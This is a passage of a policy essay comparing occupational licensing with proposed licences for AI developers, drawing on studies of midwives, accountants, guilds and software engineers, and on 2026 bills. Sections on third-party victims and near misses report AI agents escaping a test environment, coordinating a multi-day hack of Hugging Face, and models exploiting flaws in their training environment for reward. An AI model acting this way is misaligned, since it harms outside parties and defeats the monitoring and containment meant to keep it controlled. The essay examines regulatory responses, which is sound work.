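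Evidence on doctors from the same period is weaker. Law and Kim (2005), whose work Anderson and colleagues summarise, scored each state on requirements such as an exam, a four-year medical school and an internship. Stricter states had fewer maternal deaths and fewer deaths from appendicitis. Law and Kim considered appendicitis the more convincing test because it occurs more or less at random. But they had figures only for 1910, 1920 and 1930, and figures on maternal deaths only for the last two of those years, so some other change in the stricter states could explain the results.

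More recent midwifery laws, by contrast, seem to have made a service easier to obtain. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states gave mothers more choice by licensing midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. The effect of licensing on supply therefore depends partly on what the law allowed before.

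### Teachers, and workers whom employers misjudge

Farronato and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found few cases in which stricter licensing improved quality. One was teaching, where Larsen (2015) found some improvement, mainly in high-income areas. In later work, Larsen and co-authors judged teachers by how selective their colleges had been, though a degree from a selective college doesn't guarantee good teaching. They found that stricter requirements, especially for academic coursework, raised the low end of this measure among secondary-school teachers. Minimum standards are meant to have this effect, and a study that looked only at the average could miss it.

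Licences can also help workers who face discrimination. An employer who can't tell how capable an applicant is may rely on race or sex instead, and a licence provides better evidence. Blair and Chung (2018) found smaller pay gaps for women and minorities among licensed workers than among unlicensed ones. Anderson and colleagues report that Law and Marks (2009) found midwife licensing made women more likely to work as midwives, particularly if they weren't white. This helps people who can get the licence, but an expensive requirement may keep out others in the same groups.

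### Accountants and the fifth year of study

Accountancy is the licensed occupation closest to AI auditing. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may audit the accounts of American public companies. Investors rely on these audits but don't choose the auditor, so an incompetent auditor can harm people other than the client.

Candidates for a certified public accountant's licence once needed 120 semester hours of college, which usually took four years. After a series of bank failures in the 1980s, the profession faced the threat of new federal regulation and proposed its own reforms, including a requirement of 150 hours, or about a fifth year. In 1988, 84 per cent of the voting members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants backed the change, which applied to new members from 2000. Florida had already enacted the 150-hour rule in 1983, and every other state eventually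 followed. Supporters said it would attract better candidates and improve audits.

States adopted the rule at different times, so Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, could compare universities in states that had it with universities in states that didn't yet. Using records of first-time CPA exam candidates from 1984 to 2004, he found that the rule reduced their number by about 15 per cent. Candidates had rushed to take the exam the year before the rule took effect, raising numbers by 21 per cent, so some of the later fall may be due to people taking it earlier than they otherwise would have. But numbers stayed low for up to three years, which a one-year rush probably can't explain.

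If the rule had mainly discouraged weak candidates, the average quality of those remaining would have risen. Barrios compared people who passed all four parts of the exam on their first attempt with people who failed all four. The first group shrank by 10 per cent and the second by 14 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule seems to have discouraged strong and weak candidates about equally. An extra year at college may cost strong candidates more, because they could be earning a good salary elsewhere. Discouraging people who would have failed does little for quality anyway, since the exam already keeps them out unless they pass later.

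Barrios then looked at whether CPAs who had met the 150-hour requirement did better in their careers. He collected online résumés for 17,592 CPAs from 11 states and compared people of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Those under the rule were not promoted or made partner any faster, stayed with their employers about as long, and were no more likely to remain in public accounting. Supporters had promised better communication skills, so he also compared the job descriptions in the résumés, which were slightly shorter under the rule but no different in complexity.

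Barrios designed the sample to detect differences of roughly 10 to 25 per cent, so he could have missed a smaller improvement. People also write their own résumés, and some don't post one. An earlier version of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that CPAs under the rule earned more and left public accounting faster. In the 2021 version, they left at similar rates, and Barrios wrote that data on CPAs' wages were unavailable. The fall in the number of candidates is a firmer result because several earlier studies had also found it.

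More importantly, Barrios did not test whether the rule led to better audits. He avoided judging individual accountants by audit results because those results also depend on the client's business, its managers' incentives and the threat of lawsuits. Nor did he measure audit fees, though an economic model he cites predicts that the rule would raise them and benefit CPAs who had qualified before it. The study is good evidence that the fifth year reduced entry and some evidence that it didn't produce more capable accountants. It can't show whether auditors should need a licence at all, since every accountant studied had one.

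The 150-hour rule may have produced disappointing results partly because it specified the amount of study but left most of the content open. Most states did not require more accounting and business courses, and candidates could make up the extra hours with a second major or with courses that led to no degree. Midwives' instruction, by contrast, concentrated on cleanliness and when to call a doctor, where mistakes could kill mothers. Licensing rules for AI auditors could have the same flaw as the 150-hour rule if they counted years of education or experience without checking whether applicants could find faults in a model or a company's safety practices.

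*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the drop in new candidates was 13 per cent greater among minorities than among others. Evidence on parents' income and financial aid suggested that the cost of the extra year was the main reason.

States have since begun to relax the rule. In January 2025 Ohio enacted a law that lets candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work experience, as long as they have a bachelor's degree and pass the exam. Other states passed similar laws in 2025 and 2026. Candidates still need a licence, and qualifying still takes time, but they can earn a salary during the extra year instead of paying tuition. Any effect on the number of people entering the profession will soon be visible. Any effect on audits will take longer to appear, because new accountants need years to reach positions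 where they are responsible for an audit.

### Where quality improved

The clearest improvement came when states first set a basic requirement for a dangerous occupation. Tightening an existing licence has usually reduced competition or entry with no measurable gain in quality, as it did for home services and accountants, though teaching is a partial exception. This may be because the first requirement removes the most dangerous providers or teaches providers the most important precautions, which leaves less for later requirements to achieve.

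However, the studies also measured quality in different ways. Anderson and colleagues counted deaths, whereas the studies of home services and accountants used reviews and careers. Stricter rules might have prevented a few serious accidents or frauds without affecting reviews or careers. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) measured health directly by examining the teeth of US Air Force recruits, as Anderson and colleagues report. Recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest licensing for dentists had no better dental health than the others, although stricter rules seemed to raise the price of basic treatment. This supports the view that stricter licensing adds little to quality, though tooth decay is common and rarely fatal.

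### Why ratings and wages miss rare disasters

At the average death rate in the midwifery study, a midwife who attended five births a year would lose a mother about once in 31 years. Reducing the risk by 7 per cent would lengthen this to about 33 years. Neither families nor the midwife could have noticed the difference. Anderson and colleagues could detect it only because they had four decades of records from whole states.

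Online ratings have the same problem. Suppose careless electricians cause a fatal fire in one job out of 10,000 and careful ones in one out of 100,000. After 100 jobs each, 99 per cent of the careless electricians would still have caused no fatal fires. If every electrician on a website were careless instead of careful, and every extra fire turned a five-star review into a one-star review, the average rating would fall by less than 0.0004 stars. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data might not reveal extremely rare but serious mistakes. They add that customers may discover dangerous work too late to review it and may not consider harm to other people.

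Wages are also a poor guide to quality. They can rise because licensed workers are more skilled or because there are fewer of them. Employers and customers can pay more only for the quality they notice and care about. A company may be happy with an accountant who overlooks its fraud, and the accountant may be promoted for keeping the client. Barrios found that states where CPAs had better careers also tended to have better audits, which suggests that career success is related to quality. But that relationship is between state averages, and it may not hold for the rare audit that goes disastrously wrong.

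Kleiner and Soltas inferred the value of licensing from what customers were willing to spend, so they had to assume that it has no effect on outsiders. As they point out, a customer may not pay enough to protect passers-by from a dangerous building site. They calculated that licensing would do more good than harm only if each year of required training benefited outsiders at least about as much as it benefited customers. They thought this implausible for the occupations they studied, but they knew of no research that had measured such benefits separately.

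It would be hard to repeat the midwifery study for AI. Anderson and colleagues could compare 48 states, and enough mothers died each year to show whether a law had worked. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the disasters that a licence is supposed to prevent may never have happened before. A licence for developers could prevent a catastrophe or only raise prices, and customer satisfaction would be much the same in either case.

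## Where does the comparison with a guild or licensed trade break down?

Guilds controlled many European crafts and trades centuries before American states licensed midwives and opticians. A guild was an association of people in the same trade, usually within one town. Anyone who wanted to practise the craft had to join, and the guild limited admission. Guilds also set the terms of apprenticeship and inspected members' goods, often stamping those that passed. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie adds in *Guilds and the Economy* that they tried to keep prices high and output low, blocked inventions that might threaten their business, and held down wages. They usually refused to take women as apprentices.

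Historians disagree about whether this benefited anyone else. Epstein (1998) argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds existed mainly to pass on skills. A master lost money on apprentices in their early years, when they produced little, and recovered it later, when they were skilled but still cheap. Masters who expected apprentices to leave halfway for better pay would have been reluctant to teach them. A guild could solve this by shutting out anyone who had not served the full term.

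Ogilvie thinks guilds mainly collected economic rents. For *The European Guilds* (2019), she analysed 17,384 observations from 23 societies over nine centuries, according to her *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*. Jan de Vries's review of the book says she found that guilds' quality controls served their members and not customers, and that apprenticeship had little to do with guilds. Some historians take guilds' long survival as a sign that they were useful. Ogilvie's *Rehabilitating the guilds* (2008) replies that an inefficient institution can last a long time. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), she argues that guilds lasted because they shared their rents with political elites, who enforced their privileges in return. De Vries asks how large the resulting loss was, since industries in every age have sought favours and thousands of examples of restriction do not measure the loss.

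The benefits Epstein describes and the rents Ogilvie describes both depended on a guild's power to stop outsiders from working. A modern licence needs the same power, and it works best under further conditions. Electricians meet most of these conditions, but AI developers fit them much less well. A householder who hires a bad electrician usually suffers the consequences and knows whom to blame. Faulty wiring is common enough for inspectors to learn which mistakes start fires, and examiners can test whether candidates make those mistakes. An electrician who loses the licence has to stop work. An electrician also has to be in Ohio to rewire a house there, so the state can enforce its rules.

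### When the victim is not a customer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated among themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

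Hugging Face was not involved as a customer, so it had no chance to check OpenAI's qualifications beforehand or choose a more careful developer. The model that did most of the hacking was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a licence that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

Professional regulation is possible even when bad work harms people other than the client. Courts have let such people recover losses from negligent accountants, for example. But a licensing board usually learns about bad work from dissatisfied clients, and here the developer had no client who could complain.

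California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 for creating a public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

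### Learning from near misses

Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Small failures like these are therefore frequent enough to study, and developers could learn from one another's failures. Airlines once kept their safety problems to themselves, but their professional associations now encourage them to share incident reports, which can lead to changes in procedures and aircraft design.

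People still have to recognise a near miss. About two months before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. California now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI has conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

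Small failures also provide little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and with so few developers, a record without catastrophes provides almost none. Suppose ten developers each work for three years without causing a disaster. Each could still have a yearly risk as high as 9.5 per cent, because even at that level, all ten would avoid a disaster by luck about one time in 20. If 10,000 electricians had the same clean record, the same reasoning would put the upper limit on their yearly risk at about 0.01 per cent. The calculation also assumes the risk stays constant. Wiring changes slowly, but a developer's next model may be able to do things its last one could not, so experience goes out of date faster.

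### Copies and borders

A developer that loses its licence can stop training new models, just as a surgeon who loses one stops operating, but it cannot recall model weights it has already published. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The regulator therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

Many strong models with published weights come from companies outside the United States. Hugging Face responded to the July attack by running a Chinese model on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). An American licence for training models would not have applied to the Chinese company that made it. A law against running unlicensed models might have, but it would have taken a useful defence away from Hugging Face.

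Guilds had a similar problem with craftsmen who worked outside the town, but the town could search carts at its gates. The United States could require foreign companies to get a licence before selling AI services to Americans, and it could forbid American websites to host unlicensed weights. Stopping private downloads would be much harder, and the United States could not stop a criminal in another country from using a published model to attack an American hospital. An American licence would be most effective for the newest models of American companies, until someone abroad published an equally capable model.

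Auditors fit the model of a licensed trade better than developers do, because a government that requires an audit can decide whose reports it accepts, wherever the auditor lives. If it withdraws an auditor's licence, the auditor's later reports no longer satisfy the law, and the government can order a new audit to replace an old one. But a careless auditor, like a careless developer, mainly endangers people who are not its customers.

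### The attempt to license software engineers

The closest precedent for licensing AI engineers is the American attempt to license software engineers. Texas became the first state to license them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality and reliability, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022).

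At first there was no exam in software engineering. Texas let some people qualify by experience alone until 2006, and others had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. Engineering societies and the Texas licensing board then developed a software exam, which began in 2013.

Hardly anyone took the software engineering PE exam. NCEES, the national council that ran it, counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings. In April 2017 there were 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 in chemical engineering and 90 in architectural engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped the software engineering exam after April 2019.

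Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exam services, said it was hard to get people to take an exam when state boards were not regulating the profession. According to IEEE-USA InSight, candidates also had to pass a general engineering exam first, and many competent software engineers lacked the right background for it. Hadley adds that few states beyond Texas took an interest, that Texas allowed generous exemptions, and that enforcement was limited. She concludes that the experience does not bode well for licensing AI developers.

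Most software engineers could work without the licence, so the experience is less discouraging than it looks. In practice, the licence was closer to a certificate that few employers wanted. We cannot tell from the low numbers whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer, but they do suggest that AI engineers would ignore a licence with similar exemptions. They also suggest that a board that borrowed its exam from an older profession might turn away competent people for not knowing things they never use.

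### Is there a settled standard of care?

Licensing boards and courts both have to decide what counts as bad work. If a buyer sues a home inspector for missing a fault, the jury decides whether the inspector took reasonable care. It can find against an inspector who followed the industry's standard checklist if it thinks the checklist was deficient. In a malpractice case against a doctor, the jury usually decides only whether the doctor followed practices that other doctors accept, a standard known as customary care.

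*Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (Choi, 2021) reported that every American court to consider the question had refused to treat software developers as professionals in this sense. In the leading case, from 1992, the judge listed features of a profession that software development lacked, including compulsory licences, a demanding code of ethics and a system of discipline.

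Choi thought this was the wrong test. Choi argued that customary care makes sense when bad results are inevitable, they come from real uncertainty in the field, and society cannot do without the service. Electricians do not meet these conditions, because they largely agree on how to wire a house safely. Software developers do, in Choi's view, because any complex program will contain undetected faults however carefully people design and test it.

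Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, was less sure about people who train AI models. They choose the training data and some settings, often by trial and error, and an algorithm does the rest. Choi thought experts might eventually agree on standards for much of this work, partly because errors are easier to measure than in ordinary software, but still saw a strong case that the theory was too immature to support an objective standard of reasonable care.

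According to Axios, OpenAI later found that in one training run, some models received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. An examiner would need to know in advance which training choices lead to such behaviour, but OpenAI identified this problem only when it investigated the attack.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, instead treats the lack of agreed standards as a reason to make AI engineering a licensed profession, because a profession would force engineers to develop some. Doctors have rules against bad practice even though they don't always know why the drugs they prescribe work. Her model for writing such rules is the American manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years. Rules for AI engineers that took as long to write might be out of date before they were finished.

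Sharma and Choi also disagree about what a licence would do in court. Sharma expects judges to refuse AI engineers the customary care standard unless the law requires them to qualify for a licence and follow set standards. Choi considers a licence neither necessary nor sufficient, and points out that many occupations have adopted licences and codes without being recognised as professions. The 1992 decision supports Sharma's prediction about judges, whether or not the judges' test is a good one.

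Customary care could also protect careless developers. According to a Jotwell review of Choi's article, this standard would strengthen people who push for better practices, because the law would enforce the AI community's customs. But it would enforce bad customs too. If every major lab tested hacking agents in equally leaky environments, a developer could defend itself by showing that it was no worse than the others.

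### What a profession of AI engineers could do

Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would undergo training, follow technical and ethical rules, and answer to a disciplinary tribunal that could suspend or revoke their licences. A witness mentioned the idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

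This plan's most useful feature is that engineers could refuse an employer's orders. Sharma compares them to doctors. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the profession decided that publishing the weights of very capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not require its engineers to do it.

A code of ethics alone would not give engineers this power, because the employer could hand the job to someone else. With a compulsory licence, the replacement would have to follow the same rules. Hadley reports a study by McNamara and colleagues in which reading the ACM's code of ethics made no difference to how students and professionals responded to 11 software dilemmas. The study did not test what people would do if they could lose their livelihood for breaking the code.

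Hadley also cites the objection that AI failures can rarely be traced to one person. Sharma responds by citing the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held the engineer whose seal approved the design responsible for all of it. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, one person would have been answerable for the whole test and would have had good reason to take the alert of 27 June seriously.

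Sharma's licence may not have covered that test, however. She would exempt academic research and open-source work, and she compares people in research labs to doctors who study new treatments without practising medicine. She would also let the licensing board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. The July attack came from a test, and mainly from an unreleased research model. A board would have to include such work explicitly, or the licence would miss some of developers' most dangerous work.

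Sharma accepts that professions often protect themselves, as medicine has, and that medical boards lack the money and staff to discipline bad doctors. She suggests appointing as many outsiders as practising engineers to the engineers' licensing board, and letting a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the rules. She prefers licensing individuals to licensing companies, partly because engineers could take their licences with them and start new companies, whereas company licences would concentrate talent in the largest firms. But engineers would also need the computers to train a frontier model, so few could use a licence to start a rival to OpenAI.

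### The case for treating AI as a hazardous activity

Choi suggested a different precedent, early aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American law classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. The law therefore imposed strict liability, which meant that operators had to pay for any harm their flying caused, even if they had been careful. Companies that blast rock are usually under the same rule today, and have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows however carefully they laid the charges.

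Choi recommended the same rule for AI for the time being. The rule avoids having to define good practice, because the court does not have to decide whether the developer took enough care. It also covers people who never dealt with the developer. By Choi's reasoning, courts should move to another standard once society depends on AI, so part of the argument has weakened since 2024 as AI has become much more common in everyday life. But wider use does not make an agent that is good at hacking any easier to contain.

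A developer would have different incentives under customary care and strict liability. Suppose better containment for a series of tests costs $2 million and removes a one-in-ten chance of an escape that would do $50 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $5 million, so the containment is worth buying. If no other developer uses it, a developer under customary care can skip it, save $2 million and owe nothing for an escape. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $5 million in damages without the containment, so it buys it. But if it could pay only $10 million before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $1 million, and it would again skip the containment.

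For this reason, governments do not rely only on damages to control dangerous work. Rules for explosives, for example, cover how people store them and how far from houses. An equivalent rule for AI might require test environments to have no internet connection, or require a test to stop after a serious alert until someone independent has reviewed it. People who handle explosives often need a licence as well, but they must still store the explosives safely.

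## What licences for AI developers have been proposed, and what would they require?

In August 2024, American AI developers needed no licence. Any firm in the country could legally train a model of any size, whatever the risk, as Salvador (2024) observed in *Certified Safe*. Senators and AI companies had by then been discussing a licence for more than a year.

### The first proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.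 Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents.

The two proposals, neither of which Congress enacted, would have covered different companies. A small firm that makes facial-recognition software for the police would have needed a licence under the senators' framework, but probably not under Altman's, because its model could do only one thing.

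Anderljung and colleagues proposed a licence for releasing a model and possibly another for developing one. To get a development licence, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. It would keep a release licence only while it met the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues compared the development licence to American rules on dangerous germs and toxins, under which most people who keep these must register, undergo a security check, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

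Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing the models that existed then might be excessive. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations meet the requirements, since regulation can strengthen incumbents.

### A licence from first plan to last update

Salvador's proposal is one of the most complete. It copies the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft, and would license every AI model above a compute threshold rather than the company that develops it.

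The process begins before training, when the developer describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how the model's abilities will progress and shows that it has put agreed safety and security measures in place. Training may start only after the regulator authorises it.

While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. For example, the regulator might require that the finished model not help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the developer might plan to give skilled testers 200 hours to try to get that help from it. Salvador also recommends estimating the model's abilities at checkpoints during training. If a developer forecast that the half-trained model would find 10 per cent of the security flaws in a test, and it found 40 per cent, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the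 forecast for the finished model.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card setting out the conditions of release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. If the card allowed only an online service, the developer could sell access to the model but would break the law by publishing its weights.

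Salvador chose aviation partly for its safety record. Only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure makes the approval process look more reliable than it was, because it excludes deaths abroad. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. It had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and an AI regulator that knew less about the models than their developers did would be tempted to do the same.

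### What drug approval has that AI lacks

The better-known comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for sore throats that killed more than 100 people. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the FDA's review period to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs work. It also made companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

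*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, considers whether FDA-style approval regulation would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases its permission at least partly on the results. The paper finds that AI fits this system badly in several ways.

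One difficulty is defining the product. A tablet approved by the FDA keeps the same ingredients, but an AI developer may retrain a released model, connect it to new tools or let customers adapt it. If every such change needed fresh approval, the regulator would have to review a great many applications. If none did, the approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use. Several companies may also share the work. For instance, one may train the model and another may connect it to its customers' bank accounts, and the regulator would have to decide which of them needed permission.

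AI also has no accepted equivalent of the clinical trial, in which researchers give some patients a drug and others a placebo and compare the results. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies of it, the true death rate among similar patients is very probably below 0.1 per cent. By the same reasoning, if a model answers 3,000 test questions without giving a dangerous answer, its failure rate on similar questions is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if users ask it a million such questions a day, that could still mean 1,000 dangerous answers. The test is also weak evidence of how the model will respond to questions that criminals design to get past its safeguards, a problem drug trials don't have.

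Carpenter and Ezell added that some harms from AI are too uncertain for anyone to assign them a probability, and that they may spread far beyond the user. They left open the option of requiring approval, but thought regulators could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation while researchers improved the tests.

### Which of the 2026 proposals are licences?

Congress's 1962 change to drug law helps in sorting the more recent proposals. If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a veto can go ahead. By this test, the main American proposals of 2026 would not require licences, although some would give the government similar power.

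Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. They would also have to publish a summary of the results and have an outside evaluator review their risk reports. They would not need an official's approval to release a model.

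As one option, the framework would let a government agency act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

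The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release any more covered models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. A developer under such an order would be in much the same position as one that had lost its licence.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy or stopping it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second restraint, the agency could do nothing about a model it considered dangerous if the developer had published its reports and a qualified evaluator with enough time and access had agreed that the risk was low, so the evaluator would have more influence over the release than the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan as an FAA-style testing regime, but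 the FAA must approve a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. The power to block training is a veto, while the waiting period is neither a veto nor a licence because it ends automatically. It could still slow development considerably. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait before each model could help build its successor would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to six.

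Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That wait would allow 26 generations a year, so it would hardly slow a company whose training runs take months.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is worded more like a licence. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The bill defines a large developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and over three years has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI.

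However, the statement asks only for names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fee covers the cost of running the scheme. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill sets no test of competence at this stage and gives officials no power to refuse a company that files and pays. The penalty for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1 per cent of what even the smallest of these companies would spend on AI in an average year.

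The bill's other requirements are heavier. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The very largest would also have to hire an auditor that holds a government licence. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order another 90. The Secretary could renew the final order repeatedly by making a new finding each time. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

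This power is strong but applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill would probably have required a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because it counts a developer's loss of control over a frontier model as a serious incident. An emergency order would have been harder to justify unless the Secretary could show that the agents were about to do far more damage than they did.

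The bill would also stop states from making developers meet state approval requirements aimed at preventing catastrophes. Anthropic would accept such a limit only if the federal law were at least as strict as its own framework, and Lotz quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas. The bill's prospects are uncertain. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

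The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Unlike a licensing law, it would give developers no way to get permission for such systems, however careful they were.

| Proposal | Before training | Before release | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
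| Salvador's design | Wait for authorisation | Wait for certification | A licence for each model |
| Anthropic's framework | No permission needed | Test and publish, but no permission needed | A veto on listed grounds |
| Amodei's essay | Government may block risky training | Outside testing | A veto, plus a waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act | File a statement and pay a fee | Publish a report on the model | Registration, plus an emergency veto |
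| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbidden for the systems it covers | Forbidden for the systems it covers | A prohibition |

The difference between a licence and a veto matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure, because its indecision delays safe models under a licence but lets dangerous ones through under a veto.

### Could a regulator do the job?

Neel Guha and colleagues examined licensing along with disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They asked which part of the government would enforce the rules, how it would stop the rules from covering more and more software, and what standards it would use when experts disagree about how to measure safety. They also warned that a rule may not address the harm that prompted it, and that some goals conflict. For example, publishing more about how a model works may help both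 outside researchers and thieves.

Agreed standards were still missing in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal that OpenAI published in June and found that the plan covered overriding state laws far more fully than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Most of what the proposed system needed did not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Under the Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this test, someone would have to estimate the value of future medical discoveries and compare it with the risk of unprecedented attacks.

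Supporters of licensing can reply that some useful conditions don't depend on a science of model safety. The requirements of the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues described were largely about security and record-keeping, which inspectors already know how to check. For example, an inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet without having to predict what a model would do with the connection. Such a licence could exclude careless developers, but it could not show that a licensed developer's model was safe.

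Inspectors would still have to know that the model existed. Salvador lists unauthorised use, including use inside the company, among the main challenges for his scheme. A drug company gains little from a drug it can't sell, but an AI developer could use an unapproved model for its own research. Salvador recommends protecting whistleblowers and finding better ways to track large amounts of computation. Neither would be foolproof, but a large training run needs many chips and employees, so it is harder to hide than a small laboratory.

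Delay is another difficulty. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei called this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 180-day review, the time Congress gave the FDA in 1962, would be more than four times as long. A company that finished a new model every two months would have three under review at any time. If every company faced the same wait, their order might not change much, but foreign developers would narrow the gap and useful models would arrive later.

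A regulator could work faster with more experts, but it would have to recruit them from the same small group of people that the companies hire from. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator with too little expertise could be captured by the industry. They suggested moving staff between roles and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued instead in a 2023 Brookings Institution article, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, that the government could impose the duties that come with a licence without requiring the licence. A law could order every developer to secure and test its models, and punish those that did not. Developers would not have to wait for permission. But as Anderljung and colleagues point out, a licence can prevent violations that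 penalties only punish afterwards. Wheeler's approach is therefore better suited to harms that a company can repair or pay for than to the release of model weights, which nobody can recall.

### Would the courts allow it?

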